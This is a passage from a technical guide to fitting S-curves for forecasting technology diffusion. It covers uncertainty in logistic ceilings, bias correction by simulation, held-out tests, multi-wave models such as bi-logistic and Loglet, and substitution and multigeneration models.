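Well before the midpoint, E is much smaller than L, so the denominator is close to 1 and Q is nearly equal to E. A forecaster can therefore estimate k from the growth rate of early data and the product L exp(−k·t0) from their level, but can learn very little about L and t0 separately. Doubling L and moving t0 later by ln(2)/k years gives exactly the same E.

Wagenvoort plots the sum of squared residuals for many combinations of L and t0. When the series has reached about 10% of the ceiling, the plot has a long, flat valley of combinations that fit almost equally well. When the series is well past its midpoint, the plot has a clear lowest point.

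The gap between Q and E is the only evidence about the ceiling. Rearranging the formula gives

(E − Q)/E = Q/L

So a logistic curve at 5% of its ceiling is 5% below the exponential, and one at 1% is only 1% below. Here are three logistic curves with k = 0.3 and the same E, next to E itself. Suppose that the true ceiling is 10,000:

| Years from the true midpoint | L = 5,000 | L = 10,000 | L = 20,000 | No ceiling |
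|---|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | 109 | 110 | 110 | 111 |
| −10 | 453 | 474 | 486 | 498 |
| −5 | 1,543 | 1,824 | 2,007 | 2,231 |
| 0 | 3,333 | 5,000 | 6,667 | 10,000 |
| 5 | 4,498 | 8,176 | 13,829 | 44,817 |
| 10 | 4,879 | 9,526 | 18,189 | 200,855 |

Ten years before the midpoint, the true curve is at just under 5% of its ceiling, and the values in all four columns are within about 5% of the true value. Adjusting k slightly during fitting can shrink these differences further. Ten years after the midpoint, the highest value is about 40 times the lowest.

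Standard error formulas show how much noise it takes to hide the gap. Because the gap is Q/L, the data measure 1/L more directly than L, and a value of zero for 1/L means no ceiling at all. Take 50 yearly observations of a curve with k = 0.3, with independent errors of 0.1 after the Fisher-Pry transform, which early in the curve means about 10% of the level. If s is the share of the ceiling reached by the last observation, the standard error of 1/L is about 0.09(1 − s)/s times its true value:

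| Share of the ceiling reached | Standard error of 1/L | Typical 95% interval for the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 170% | 0.23L to no ceiling |
| 10% | 81% | 0.39L to no ceiling |
| 20% | 36% | 0.59L to 3.4L |
| 30% | 21% | 0.71L to 1.7L |
| 50% | 9% | 0.85L to 1.2L |

These intervals are too narrow. In Wagenvoort's technology histories, the typical noise level is about 0.28 instead of 0.1, which makes the standard errors nearly three times as large and widens the interval at the midpoint to about 0.7L to 2L. Errors also persist from one year to the next, which increases the standard errors further.

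Collecting more early history hardly helps in estimating the ceiling, because the oldest observations lie so close to an exponential curve. In Wagenvoort's simulations, having 100 observations instead of 50 when the series had reached 5% of its ceiling reduced the scatter in the estimates, but was no substitute for observing the series up to 20%.

### How far off early estimates are

Wagenvoort measured the bias with the same 10,000 simulated series that he used to compare ways of fitting. They had a ceiling of 10,000 and the same growth rate, noise and number of observations as in the calculation above. At 5% of the ceiling, the median estimate was too low for both methods, on top of the wide scatter already described for least squares:

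| Method | Median estimate | Middle half of the estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher-Pry regression | 0.4L | 0.2L to 0.55L |
| Nonlinear least squares | 0.7L | 0.2L to 20L |

The true midpoint was ten years away, but the median Fisher-Pry fit put it seven years away. Forecasts from such fits followed the true curve up to about 20% of its ceiling and then flattened. The downward bias lasted until the series had reached 30–40% of the ceiling. With least squares, the average ceiling estimate was far too high, though the median was too low, because a few runs returned ceilings as large as 50L.

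The narrow range of the Fisher-Pry estimates is hard to explain from the data alone. On a ridge this flat, an unrestricted search should often move toward a very high ceiling, but these searches apparently never did. The result probably depended on where the software started and stopped on the ridge, so another program could return quite different ceilings from the same series.

Published ceilings are also likely to be too low if forecasters discard fits without a ceiling as failures. In the calculation above, estimates of 1/L at the 5% stage are about as likely to be too high as too low, but roughly 28% of them are zero or negative, meaning the best fit has no ceiling. Without those fits, the median ceiling is only about 0.6L.

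The size of the downward bias depends on the curve and the errors in the data. For Gompertz curves, Wagenvoort found it only when the data had reached less than 20% of the ceiling. When errors were a constant percentage of the level and he fitted the logarithms, there was almost no bias at 10% noise, but at 25% noise it lasted until the data reached 10–15% of the ceiling. With only 20 observations and very large errors, the median estimate of the ceiling was too high at every stage. Estimates are usually too low, but because the bias varies, forecasters cannot correct it by raising every early estimate by a standard amount.

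Debecker and Modis (1994) ran about 35,000 fits on artificial data and tabulated the errors in all three logistic parameters in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*. As a rule of thumb, if the data cover at least half of the curve and each point is accurate to within 10%, the error in the ceiling will be less than 20% with 90% confidence. This is close to the interval at the midpoint in the table above.

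The rule is hard to apply because nobody knows in advance how much of the curve they have seen. Dividing the latest level by the fitted ceiling overstates that share whenever the fitted ceiling is too low. A series at 5% of its true ceiling appears to be at 12.5% if the fitted ceiling is 40% of the true one, and at 25% if it is 20%. It is safer to check whether the yearly increments have fallen below their peak by more than their usual variation.

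In *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (2007), Theodore Modis estimates that he had made 15,000 to 20,000 logistic fits to historical series over 22 years, and says that later data had overturned some excellent ones. In his experience, every fitting program tends to flatten the curve as early and as low as its constraints allow. To compensate, he fits each series several times with different weights on the data points and keeps the highest reasonable ceiling, which usually comes from weighting recent observations heavily.

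Even with this adjustment, Modis's forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later. He replies to critics that this was within the expected error at 95% confidence, which is fair for a single forecast. But a method that allows errors this large for a slow, well-documented series needs many more tests before anyone can say how well it works. His adjustment also relies on judgement, so two people using it may choose different ceilings.

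Modis warns that the error margins published with forecasts usually refer to 68% confidence. The outcome should therefore fall outside a stated margin of, say, ±10% about one time in three.

### Correcting the bias by simulation

If a fitting method underestimates the ceiling by a predictable proportion, simulation can estimate that proportion and undo it. Wagenvoort's correction is a version of the parametric bootstrap:

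1. Fit the series by Fisher-Pry regression. Record the growth rate k, the noise level and the number of years between the last observation and the fitted midpoint.
2. Simulate artificial series with the same k, noise level and number of observations, but with a known ceiling. Let them end at many different stages of the curve.
3. Fit each artificial series in the same way. For each stage, compute the average distance to the fitted midpoint and the average ratio of the fitted ceiling to the true one.
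4. Find the stage whose average distance matches that of the real series, and divide the real series' fitted ceiling by the ratio for that stage. If the ratio is 0.4, a fitted ceiling of 4,000 becomes 10,000.
5. Keep the corrected ceiling fixed and rerun the regression to update k and t0.

The method needs good estimates of k and the noise level, and a series that follows a single S-curve without breaks. The simulated errors must also resemble the real ones and grow in proportion to the series. Otherwise the bias depends on the size of the true ceiling, so the forecaster would have to know the ceiling to estimate it.

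In Wagenvoort's tests at 5% of the ceiling L, the correction raised the median estimate from 0.4L to about L, with the middle half of estimates between 0.6L and 1.25L. That is more precise than the data should allow, because under these settings a series at 5% of its ceiling is almost indistinguishable from one with three times the ceiling. The artificial series had the same ceiling as the test series, 10,000, and the search limits were tied to that number, which may have supplied information that a real forecaster would not have. Anyone who wants to use the method should first try it on simulated series with very different ceilings.

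The correction also weakens quickly as noise grows. When Wagenvoort doubled the noise to 0.2, the median corrected estimate was only 0.3L to 0.8L for series that had reached 1–5% of the ceiling. He also applied the method to solar power capacity, with estimated noise of 0.52, and to electric vehicles, with noise of about 0.4 and just 15 yearly observations. The corrected solar curve reaches about 9,000 gigawatts by 2030, up from 1,852 in 2024. Wagenvoort presents these projections as illustrations of the method, and the noise levels are a good reason to treat them only as illustrations.

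### How to run a held-out test

A held-out test shows how a fitting method would have performed if someone had used it in the past. It needs only the series itself:

1. Choose the curve, the error model, the starting values and the rule for rejecting a fit before looking at any results.
2. Pick an early date and remove all later data. If the source has since revised its figures, use the ones available at that date. Modis went back to his data on American AIDS victims after ten years and found that some values had changed by up to 80%.
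3. Fit the curve. Record the ceiling, its interval, and forecasts for fixed horizons such as one, three and five years.
4. Move the date forward by a year and repeat until the data run out.
5. Score each forecast by the absolute value of ln(forecast/actual), which treats a forecast of twice the actual value the same as one of half. Score simple rivals in the same way, such as continued exponential growth or a repeat of the latest yearly increment.
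6. Count how often the outcome fell inside the stated interval. A 90% interval should contain it about 90% of the time.

Forecasts made at neighbouring dates in a series share most of their data, so ten forecasts from one series are much weaker evidence than ten from different series. While a series is still growing, nobody can check its estimated ceiling. They can check only short-term forecasts, which are weak evidence about the ceiling. For example, in the table of curves with the same E, a forecast that assumed a ceiling of 20,000 instead of 10,000 would be only 10% too high five years before the midpoint.

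The sequence of fitted ceilings is informative even when no one can score the last one. Suppose that a technology follows a Gompertz curve with a ceiling of 1,000 and k = 0.1, and that someone measures it every five years without error: 66, 192, 368, 545, 692, 800, 873 and 921. A forecaster who wrongly assumes a logistic curve can always fit the latest three points perfectly, but gets these forecasts:

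| Data up to | Latest level | Fitted ceiling | Forecast for ten years later | Actual level ten years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 10 | 368 | 528 | 514 | 692 |
| Year 15 | 545 | 744 | 711 | 800 |
| Year 20 | 692 | 879 | 835 | 873 |
| Year 25 | 800 | 948 | 906 | 921 |

The fitted ceiling rises with every new observation, and every forecast is too low. By year 15, the technology has passed the ceiling fitted in year 10. A forecaster who saw only the latest fit, which has an R² of exactly 1, would have no reason to suspect a problem.

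The estimated ceiling can drift as data are added even when the curve has the right shape. Van den Bulte and Lilien, in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, refitted the Bass model to twelve innovations as more data arrived. On average, when the observed number of adopters rose by 10%, the estimated market size m rose by about 5%, the imitation coefficient q fell by about 10%, and the innovation coefficient p rose by about 15%. They found drift of about the same size in simulated data that followed the Bass model exactly.

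They trace the problem to ill-conditioning, meaning the data contain too little information for the number of parameters. It gets worse when the data are noisier, there are fewer observations, or the latest total is further below the true ceiling. In situations typical of marketing, estimates of m and p can each be 20% too low, and estimates of q 30% too high. When they fitted more flexible models with extra parameters to data on six innovations, the estimates drifted more.

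Parameter estimates can also drift in the opposite direction. *The impact of heterogeneity and ill-conditioning on diffusion model parameter estimates* uses simulations and twelve real data sets to study curves that are more or less skewed than the Bass curve. When adoption tails off more slowly than the Bass model allows, p falls and q rises as more of the curve is observed. A forecaster should therefore treat steady drift in either direction as a warning, but should not infer the cause from the direction alone.

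### What held-out tests have found

The largest test uses Wagenvoort's 120 technology histories. He hid the later part of each series and forecast it with three curves: the logistic, the Gompertz and the asymmetric Bertalanffy-Richards curve with β = 2/3. He used Bayesian estimation, which starts from a range of plausible parameter values, called a prior, and updates it with the data. This table shows how far off the forecasts typically were, averaged over all later stages of growth. A factor of 2 means that the forecast was twice or half the actual value:

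| Share of the ceiling reached | β = 2/3 | Logistic | Gompertz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| 10% | 2.1 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| 25% | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

*Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) describes forecasts as typically accurate to within a factor of two, even when made at 5% of the ceiling. The thesis gives slightly larger errors. For forecasts made at 5%, the typical error of the β = 2/3 curve was a factor of 2.8 for the halfway level and 2.4 for the ceiling. This is still impressive for forecasts that sometimes look decades ahead, but a forecast of 1,000 is compatible with 400 or 2,500, and half of the errors were larger.

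The β = 2/3 curve does best at 5% of the ceiling, while Gompertz has the smallest errors at every later stage. Wagenvoort still prefers β = 2/3, because he finds that Gompertz forecasts are too low and that this bias partly cancels other errors. His argument is persuasive for early forecasts, where the median Gompertz forecast was only about half the actual value, but weaker at 50% of the ceiling, where Gompertz was both more accurate and less biased. An earlier study of 47 technologies, presented at the Santa Fe Institute by J. Doyne Farmer, one of Wagenvoort's supervisors, used the Gompertz curve as its universal shape. The best choice of curve is therefore less settled than the high R² values suggest.

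Part of the accuracy at 5% comes from the prior. Wagenvoort's prior assumes that the ceiling is probably far above the current level, with 36 times that level as the most likely value. The true multiple at 5% is 20, so the prior is roughly right before any data is used. When Wagenvoort replaced it with a much vaguer prior, errors grew at every stage. Forecasts of the ceiling were even more accurate at 5% than at 10% or 25%. More data should not make a forecast worse, and Wagenvoort suspects that the prior caused this result.

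The test also measured calibration, or whether outcomes given a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. At the 5% stage, the stated and actual frequencies differed by up to 30 percentage points, mainly because too many technologies grew beyond the upper end of the forecast range. Wagenvoort widened the intervals, which reduced the largest difference to 14 points. The widening worked almost as well for technologies he had not used to choose its size. The wider intervals are much more useful, but a 14-point difference is still large for someone who needs to know the chance of an extreme outcome.

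Wagenvoort kept only series that had reached at least 80% of their estimated ceilings, so technologies that stalled early or disappeared are mostly missing. The results apply to a new technology only if it goes on to complete an S-curve. He also used the full histories to choose β and the noise correlation, though he argues that this had little effect because he used the same values for every technology.

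A Bass model did much worse in the same test, with forecasts strongly biased downward. But Wagenvoort had not adapted the prior to that model, so he draws no firm conclusion about it.

The ceiling for solar power is still very uncertain. In the thesis, the median estimate is that solar has reached 2.2% of its ceiling, with a 90% interval of 0.3% to 14%. The 90% interval for solar energy in 2050 is 13 to 470 petawatt-hours a year in the thesis and about 18 to 290 in the working paper by Wagenvoort and colleagues. The medians are similar, at about 80 and 85, but the upper limit is more than a third lower in the working paper. This is to be expected when a series is still growing almost exponentially and contains little evidence about its ceiling.

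A second test is closer to AI data. Glavackij, Percia David and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond S-curves*, used monthly counts of papers in 148 subject categories of the preprint server arXiv. They fitted an S-curve to the first third of each series and again to the first two-thirds, and each time forecast the next three years. They compared it with ARIMA, a standard statistical model that predicts a series from its own recent values and errors, and with a recurrent neural network, which learned from many categories at once. For the categories that the network had not seen in training, the percentage errors were:

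| Method | First third: median | First third: mean | First two-thirds: median | First two-thirds: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-curve | 43% | 5,876% | 23% | 35% |
| ARIMA | 52% | 60% | 27% | 50% |
| Neural network | 32% | 43% | 25% | 39% |

With only the first third of the data, the S-curve's median error was moderate, but its mean error was enormous because a few forecasts failed completely. In a category with no growth yet, the fitting procedure could place the start of an exponential rise at the end of the data, which slightly improved the fit but predicted rapid growth that never happened. These forecasts were too high, while the ceilings in Wagenvoort's simulations were too low, but both errors occurred because the data contained too little evidence about the later curve.

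Glavackij and colleagues conclude that forecasters should prefer a simple ARIMA model to S-curves, but their results support this only for the early forecasts. With two-thirds of the data, the S-curve had the lowest median and mean percentage errors of the three methods. The comparison covers only about 15 categories, so the small differences could easily be due to chance. The ARIMA model was also a fairly weak benchmark because it omitted differencing, the usual way of handling a trend. The neural network's advantage with little data is more convincing. A plausible explanation is that it could learn from other categories what usually happens after a slow start.

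A forecaster can also avoid choosing a single curve. Meade and Islam (1998), in *Technological Forecasting*, treat choosing a growth model, checking its stability and combining several models as parts of one problem. A forecaster can fit several plausible curves, drop those whose parameters are unstable in the held-out test, and average the remaining forecasts. In the earlier example of a series at 100 whose growth has just peaked, the logistic, β = 2/3 and Gompertz ceilings have a geometric mean of 227. The range from 200 to 272 is also worth reporting, because the interval from any single fit leaves out uncertainty about the curve's shape. Averaging does not solve the problem of the ridge, however. Well before the midpoint, all of these curves are nearly exponential, so the three ceilings and their average are poorly determined.

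### When to take the ceiling from outside

If the ceiling is known by definition, as with a market share or a test score, a forecaster should fix L at that value instead of estimating it. This removes the ridge, because only k and t0 remain unknown, and even early data determine both fairly well.

Many outside ceilings, such as the number of firms that could profitably use a product, are themselves estimates. They are worth using when they are more accurate than a fitted ceiling. Suppose an outside estimate has a typical error of 30%. By the standard error formula above, if the noise level is 0.1, the outside estimate is more accurate than a fitted ceiling until the series reaches about a quarter of the true ceiling. With the more realistic noise level of 0.28, it remains more accurate until the series is almost halfway to the true ceiling. Past the midpoint, the data usually give the better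 estimate, and a persistent conflict between the two suggests that the outside estimate is wrong.

Wagenvoort's tests give some direct evidence that outside knowledge helps. Forecasts made at 5% of the ceiling improved considerably when he gave the model a prior suited to each technology's approximate stage of growth. He argues that analysts can judge this stage from the shape of the curve, but that seems doubtful at 5%, when the curve is still almost exponential. The improvement is therefore better read as showing how much real outside information would help. Narrow priors made forecasts substantially worse for technologies that did not match them, so an uncertain outside ceiling is better entered as a range than as a single number.

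An outside ceiling can also move. Natural gas and hydropower had nearly stopped gaining share of the world's energy use, but their output kept growing because total energy use was rising by about 2% a year. When Wagenvoort hid the last 30 years of data and forecast the output of both sources with a fixed ceiling, actual output rose above the forecast range. Forecasting each source's share instead gave reasonable results, and so did forecasting output with a ceiling that grew by 2% a year. However, he chose the 2% after looking at energy growth over the whole period, including the hidden years, which makes the growing ceiling a weaker test.

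Nuclear power shows the opposite danger. The model's median forecast for 2024, based on data up to 1974, was about 11,000 terawatt-hours a year, more than four times the actual figure of roughly 2,500. Accidents and regulation later slowed growth in a way the earlier data could not reveal. An outside estimate made at the time might have been no better, because many people in the 1970s expected nuclear power to become a dominant energy source.

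When no credible outside estimate of the ceiling exists and the data are too early to provide one, a forecaster can assume several ceilings and report what each implies. Wagenvoort does this for the International Energy Agency's scenario for reaching net-zero emissions, in which solar capacity grows from 2.2 terawatts in 2024 to 24.2 in 2050. If the ceiling is below 25 terawatts, solar is unlikely to reach the scenario's milestones on time, and if it is higher, solar should reach them early. Readers can then decide which ceiling they find plausible and see how much the forecast depends on that choice.

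## Fitting two or more S-curves to one series

A ceiling can move because a new technology has raised it, and forecasters often handle this by adding a second S-curve. Suppose the invented product from earlier, with its ceiling of 900 users, gets a redesign that attracts a new group of customers. This second wave has a ceiling of 1,800, a midpoint in year 12 and the same growth rate of 0.69:

| Year | First wave | Second wave | Total | Added that year |
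|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180 | 2 | 182 | 81 |
| 4 | 450 | 7 | 457 | 153 |
| 6 | 720 | 28 | 748 | 134 |
| 8 | 847 | 106 | 953 | 98 |
| 10 | 886 | 360 | 1,246 | 173 |
| 12 | 896 | 900 | 1,796 | 303 |
| 14 | 899 | 1,440 | 2,339 | 241 |
| 16 | 900 | 1,694 | 2,594 | 94 |

The increments peak at 157 in year 5, fall to 98 in year 8 and peak again at 303 in year 12. A single logistic curve's increments have only one peak, so two clear peaks are the most obvious reason to try a second curve.

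A second wave can also show up, less obviously, as a pattern in the residuals. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 3,600, a growth rate of 0.26 and a midpoint in year 12 fits the sixteen yearly totals about as well as any single logistic can, with an R² of 0.99. But the totals lie above the curve in years 4 to 8, below it in years 9 to 12 and above it again in years 13 to 15, by as much as 120 users. The fitted ceiling is also a third too high, since the two waves together end at 2,700. Asymmetric growth or correlated errors could cause the same pattern in the residuals, so a separate test is needed to decide whether the data justify a second curve.

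### Adding two curves

The bi-logistic model, which Meyer (1994), in *Bi-logistic growth*, proposed for systems with two phases of growth, is the sum of two logistic curves:

Q(t) = L1 / (1 + exp(−k1(t − t1))) + L2 / (1 + exp(−k2(t − t2)))

Here t1 and t2 are the midpoints. The phases can follow one another or overlap. If the series starts from an established level, the forecaster adds a constant to the formula, which makes seven parameters instead of six.

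Adding the curves treats the waves as independent and the first wave's contribution as permanent. This suits running totals, because a paper on an abandoned technique stays in the count. It suits counts of current users less well, because some people in the second wave may already have been counted in the first.

To fit the model:

1. Plot the increments and find the low point between the peaks. If the increments are too jagged to show one, average them over a few years or choose the split by eye.
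2. Fit a logistic curve to the data before the split.
3. Subtract that curve from the whole series and fit a second logistic curve to what remains.
4. Use the six estimates as starting values for a joint fit, in which the algorithm adjusts all of them at once. Keep the ceilings and growth rates positive, and choose the error model as for a single curve.
5. Repeat the joint fit from many other starting points, with the midpoints spread over the whole period and a little beyond it. Keep the best fit, but also list any others that are nearly as good.
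6. Plot the residuals and each decomposed curve.

The joint fit is necessary because the waves overlap. In the invented series, 106 of the 953 users in year 8 already belong to the second wave. Fitting a single logistic curve to the first eight totals includes these users in the first wave, so the estimated ceiling for that wave is about 1,050 instead of 900.

Rough starting values are often good enough. The first peak in the increments comes around the end of year 4, when the total is 457, so doubling the total gives a first ceiling of 914. The second peak comes around year 12, when the total is 1,796. Subtracting 914 and doubling the rest gives a second ceiling of about 1,760. Since a logistic curve grows by about kL/4 a year at its midpoint, the heights of the peaks give a growth rate of 0.69 for both waves. The joint fit then has to adjust the ceilings only slightly to reach their true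 values of 900 and 1,800.

Running the fit from many starting points matters more with two curves than with one, because the algorithm may use both curves to describe the larger wave or fit one of them to a few unusual years. Two runs may also give the same answer with the curves in opposite order. This is harmless, and requiring t1 to be earlier than t2 prevents it. If several quite different pairs of curves fit almost equally well, the forecaster should report them all.

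Subtracting the fitted second curve from the data isolates the first wave, and the Fisher-Pry transform can then be applied to the remainder with L1 as the ceiling. The same procedure works for the second wave, subtracting the first curve and using L2. Each set of transformed points should lie close to a straight line. The points are informative only while a wave is between roughly 10% and 90% of its ceiling, because outside that range the transform magnifies small errors in the other curve.

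Knowing the first ceiling well does not help to estimate the ceiling of a second wave that has yet to pass its midpoint.

### Two waves of population growth

Marchetti, Meyer and Ausubel (1996), in *Human Population Dynamics Revisited with the Logistic Model*, report Meyer's bi-logistic fit to the population of England from 1541 to 1975. These are the estimates, with the growth rates calculated from the rise times:

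| | Ceiling | Midpoint | Rise from 10% to 90% | Growth rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First wave | 5 million | 1540 | 132 years | 0.033 |
| Second wave | 48 million | 1892 | 166 years | 0.026 |

The two curves add up to 2.5 million people in 1541, 5.3 million in 1700, 8.9 million in 1800 and 48 million in 1975. Marchetti and colleagues interpret the first ceiling as the limit set by medieval technology and the second as the additional population made possible by the industrial revolution, broadly defined.

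The first curve has weak support. Its midpoint falls a year before the data begin, so its whole lower half comes from the assumption of symmetry. England also had perhaps 4 to 6 million people around 1300, before the Black Death, so much of the first wave was a recovery from plague. The series would have looked different if it had started three centuries earlier.

The second ceiling turned out too low. The two ceilings add up to 53 million people, but the 2021 census counted about 56.5 million in England alone.

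Marchetti and colleagues model Japan's population as a base of 5 million plus two S-curves, one adding 28 million centred on 1537 and the other adding 103 million centred on 1950. Their data end in 1992, and the fitted curves give about 129 million for 2008, close to the actual 128 million. The population then began to shrink, but the fitted total keeps rising toward 136 million because a sum of rising S-curves cannot decline.

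A different model fits the same two countries. Meyer and Ausubel (1999), in *Carrying capacity*, use a single logistic equation whose ceiling itself rises along an S-curve:

dQ/dt = kQ(1 − Q/L(t)), where L(t) = L1 + L2 / (1 + exp(−c(t − tL)))

Here c and tL are the growth rate and midpoint of the ceiling's rise. In the bi-logistic model the second wave starts small, whereas with a moving ceiling the whole existing population grows toward the higher limit, so growth can resume quickly. Meyer and Ausubel write that the English and Japanese cases "appear to verify the model". Since the bi-logistic model had already fitted both populations, the fits are little help in determining which mechanism was at work.

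### More than two curves

In 1999, Meyer, Yung and Ausubel extended the bi-logistic model to any number of waves. They called the method Loglet analysis, from "logistic" and "wavelet". The formula is a constant plus a sum of n logistic curves, each with three parameters. The fitting procedure is the same as for the bi-logistic model, except that the forecaster splits the series at every low point. The number of possible wrong answers grows quickly as curves are added.

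Marchetti and colleagues had already fitted four waves to the population of the United States, timed to match long cycles of economic expansion. They concede that other fits were equally good and that the interpretation is "fuzzy". They also drew a larger logistic curve through the midpoints of the four waves, an exercise they call "acrobatic". This curve levels off at around 390 million people in about 2100. Their description is fair, because four points are barely more than the minimum needed to fit a three-parameter curve, and these four were themselves uncertain.

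A series produced by a single process can also appear to contain several curves. Rządkowski (2024), in *Approximation of the Gompertz function with a multilogistic function*, shows that the sum of three logistic curves, two rising and one falling (with a negative ceiling), matches a single Gompertz curve very closely. An asymmetric wave can thus look like several symmetric ones. If a joint fit improves only when one of the ceilings is negative, the forecaster should try an asymmetric curve before looking for another technology. Even a single logistic curve can be analysed as a series of smaller ones, as Modis (1994) does in *Fractal aspects of natural growth*.

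### Technologies that share one market

When technologies compete for the same customers, one can gain share only if another loses it. The logistic substitution model extends the Fisher-Pry model to three or more competitors. In *The Dynamics of Energy Systems and the Logistic Substitution Model* (Marchetti and Nakicenovic, 1979), each technology passes through growth, saturation and decline. While technology i is growing or declining, its market share f follows a logistic curve:

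ln[f_i/(1 − f_i)] = a_i t + b_i

The slope a is positive during growth and negative during decline. Only one technology saturates at a time, and it is the oldest one whose share is still growing. Technology j, the saturating one, gets whatever the others leave:

f_j = 1 − (sum of all other shares)

Suppose an old technology has half the market in year 0 and its odds, f/(1 − f), where f is its market share, halve every year. A new technology's odds double every year, and it reaches half the market in year 8. A third technology, introduced between the two, has the rest of the market. Its share peaks at 88% in year 4, when the other two have about 6% each, and falls to just under 50% by year 8. The model needs no separate ceiling for this middle technology, because the arrival of the new one determines where the middle one's share peaks.

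The saturating technology must eventually begin its own logistic decline. Marchetti and Nakicenovic compute y = ln[f_j/(1 − f_j)], where f_j is the technology's market share. During saturation y curves downward, and they end this phase when the ratio of y's curvature to its slope reaches its minimum. From that date, y continues in a straight line at its current slope, and the next technology starts to saturate. They chose this rule because it worked for a number of past substitutions, not because a theory required it.

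The model assumes that newer technologies take share only from the saturating one, while older ones decline at fixed rates. It forecasts market shares, so forecasting absolute sales also requires an estimate of the total market. Marchetti and Nakicenovic note that outside investment often makes a new energy source grow unusually fast until it has 2–3% of the market, after which growth slows. In those cases, a line fitted only to the early data is too steep.

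They applied the model to about 300 cases and report a consistently good fit. Their forecasts were less successful. They predicted a relatively rapid phaseout of coal, but coal still supplied more than a quarter of the world's energy in 2024, about the same share as in 1979. They also point out that the model "does not predict the introduction of a new technology", so every forecast assumes that the list of competitors is complete. IIASA, the Austrian research institute where they developed the model, now describes its software for it as a tool for descriptive analysis, typically a first step before studying causes.

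A more general alternative gives each technology its own ceiling and adds a term for the pressure from its rival:

dQ1/dt = k1Q1(1 − (Q1 + cQ2)/L1)

with a matching equation for Q2. *Emergence of Scaling in Complex Substitutive Systems* (2017) sets this kind of competition model beside the Fisher-Pry and Norton-Bass models. If c is zero in both equations, the technologies ignore each other and their total is bi-logistic. If c is 1, every user of the rival takes up one place under the ceiling. The data can in principle determine c, but only if they record the two technologies separately.

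### New generations that take users from old ones

Norton and Bass combined growth and substitution in *A Diffusion Theory Model of Adoption and Substitution for Successive Generations* (1987). Let F1 and F2 be Bass curves that rise from 0 to 1, each starting at its generation's launch. Let m1 be the market for the first generation and m2 the additional market that the second one opens up. Shi and Chumnumpan, in *Modelling Market Dynamics of Multi-Brand and Multi-Generational Products*, give the number of units in use as

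S1 = m1F1(1 − F2)

S2 = F2(m2 + m1F1)

Suppose m1 is 1,000, m2 is 500, F1 has reached 80% and F2 has reached 40%. The first generation has attracted 800 users, but 40% of them, or 320, have moved to the second, leaving 480. The second has those 320 users plus 200 new ones, or 520 in all.

The total is 1,000 units, the same as in the additive model (800 + 200). The two models always give the same total, because adding the two equations cancels the users who switch and leaves m1F1 + m2F2. The same is true with three or more generations. A forecaster therefore cannot tell from total users alone whether a second generation is replacing the first or growing alongside it, and needs separate counts for each generation. An S-curve is the wrong model for the first generation's count, which rises and then falls to zero.

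The model uses one curve, F2, both for newcomers and for people leaving the first generation, although existing users may upgrade much faster or slower than newcomers join. Among the people it counts as switchers, it also does not separate those who had already bought the old generation from those who would have bought it but went straight to the new one. *A Generalized Norton–Bass Model for Multigeneration Diffusion* addresses this weakness, which matters to a firm forecasting its unit sales. *The dynamics of innovation diffusion* (Langrené, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a related criticism from Bass and Bass (2001), that the model mixes first and repeat purchases.

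### Multiplying the curves

A new technology may also make an existing one more valuable. If a better engine and a better road each let a truck carry twice as much, together they let it carry four times as much. A simple multiplicative two-curve model is

Q(t) = A × (1 + g1S1(t)) × (1 + g2S2(t))

Here A is the starting level, and S1 and S2 are logistic curves that rise from 0 to 1. A technology with g = 2 eventually triples the level, however far the other has progressed. In another version, the first factor is itself an S-curve that starts near zero, so the second technology adds almost nothing without the first. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) use this version in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* for AI models and their ability to reason, arguing that reasoning needs a strong base model.

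To see how much the choice can matter, take two logistic curves with ceilings of 10 and growth rates of 0.69, one with its midpoint in year 4 and the other in year 8:

| Year | First curve | Second curve | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 5.0 | 0.6 | 5.6 | 2.9 |
| 6 | 8.0 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 16.0 |
| 8 | 9.4 | 5.0 | 14.4 | 47.1 |
| 10 | 9.8 | 8.0 | 17.8 | 78.8 |
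| 12 | 10.0 | 9.4 | 19.4 | 93.7 |
| Ceiling | 10 | 10 | 20 | 100 |

The sum reaches half its ceiling in year 6, and the product about two years later. If the second technology stalled at half its ceiling, the sum would level off at 15 instead of 20, a quarter lower, while the product would level off at 50 instead of 100, a drop of half.

Fitting a sum of S-curves to the logarithm of a series makes the model multiplicative in the original units. *Bitcoin's Power Law* (2026) fits up to three logistic curves to the base-10 logarithm of the bitcoin price, so a curve with a height of 1 multiplies the price by ten. The three-curve version has ten parameters, and the paper compares it with a polynomial and a spline (a chain of short polynomials) that also have ten. This comparison is a useful control for any fit with several S-curves, because if a polynomial with no theory behind it does equally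 well, the good fit may come from flexibility alone.

Several technologies that each slow down can together look like steady exponential growth if their effects multiply. Ge and colleagues prove that the product of several logistic curves with the same growth rate and evenly spaced midpoints grows exponentially before the first midpoint, keeps growing until the last one and then levels off. This happens because growth rates add when curves are multiplied, and a logistic curve contributes its full growth rate well before its midpoint and almost nothing well after it. With three curves that each start out growing at 100% a year, the combined rate falls from about 300% to 200%, then to 100% and then to zero.

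So under this theorem, growth slows at every midpoint, not only the last. For the rate to stay roughly constant, each new technology must start contributing about when the previous one fades. The factor 1 + gS allows this when g is large, because it stays close to 1 until gS becomes significant. A multiplicative model can therefore produce steady or slowing growth, depending on when the factors start contributing.

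When one wave is nearly complete before the next begins, it may not be possible to tell from the total whether the technologies' effects add or multiply. In the invented example with waves of 900 and 1,800 users, suppose that the redesign triples the original product's appeal instead of attracting a separate group. The total is then the first wave multiplied by 1 + 2S2, where S2 rises from 0 to 1 with its midpoint in year 12. Both this total and the additive one end at 2,700 users, and they never differ by more than seven. But if the original product had reached only 450 people, the additive model would give a final total of 2,250 and the multiplicative model 1,350.

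## When the data cannot separate two curves from one

Adding a second logistic curve never makes the best fit worse, because the fitting algorithm can set the new curve's height to zero. It usually makes the fit slightly better, even when the data contain only one wave. A forecaster therefore has to check whether the data can determine all six parameters before interpreting them.

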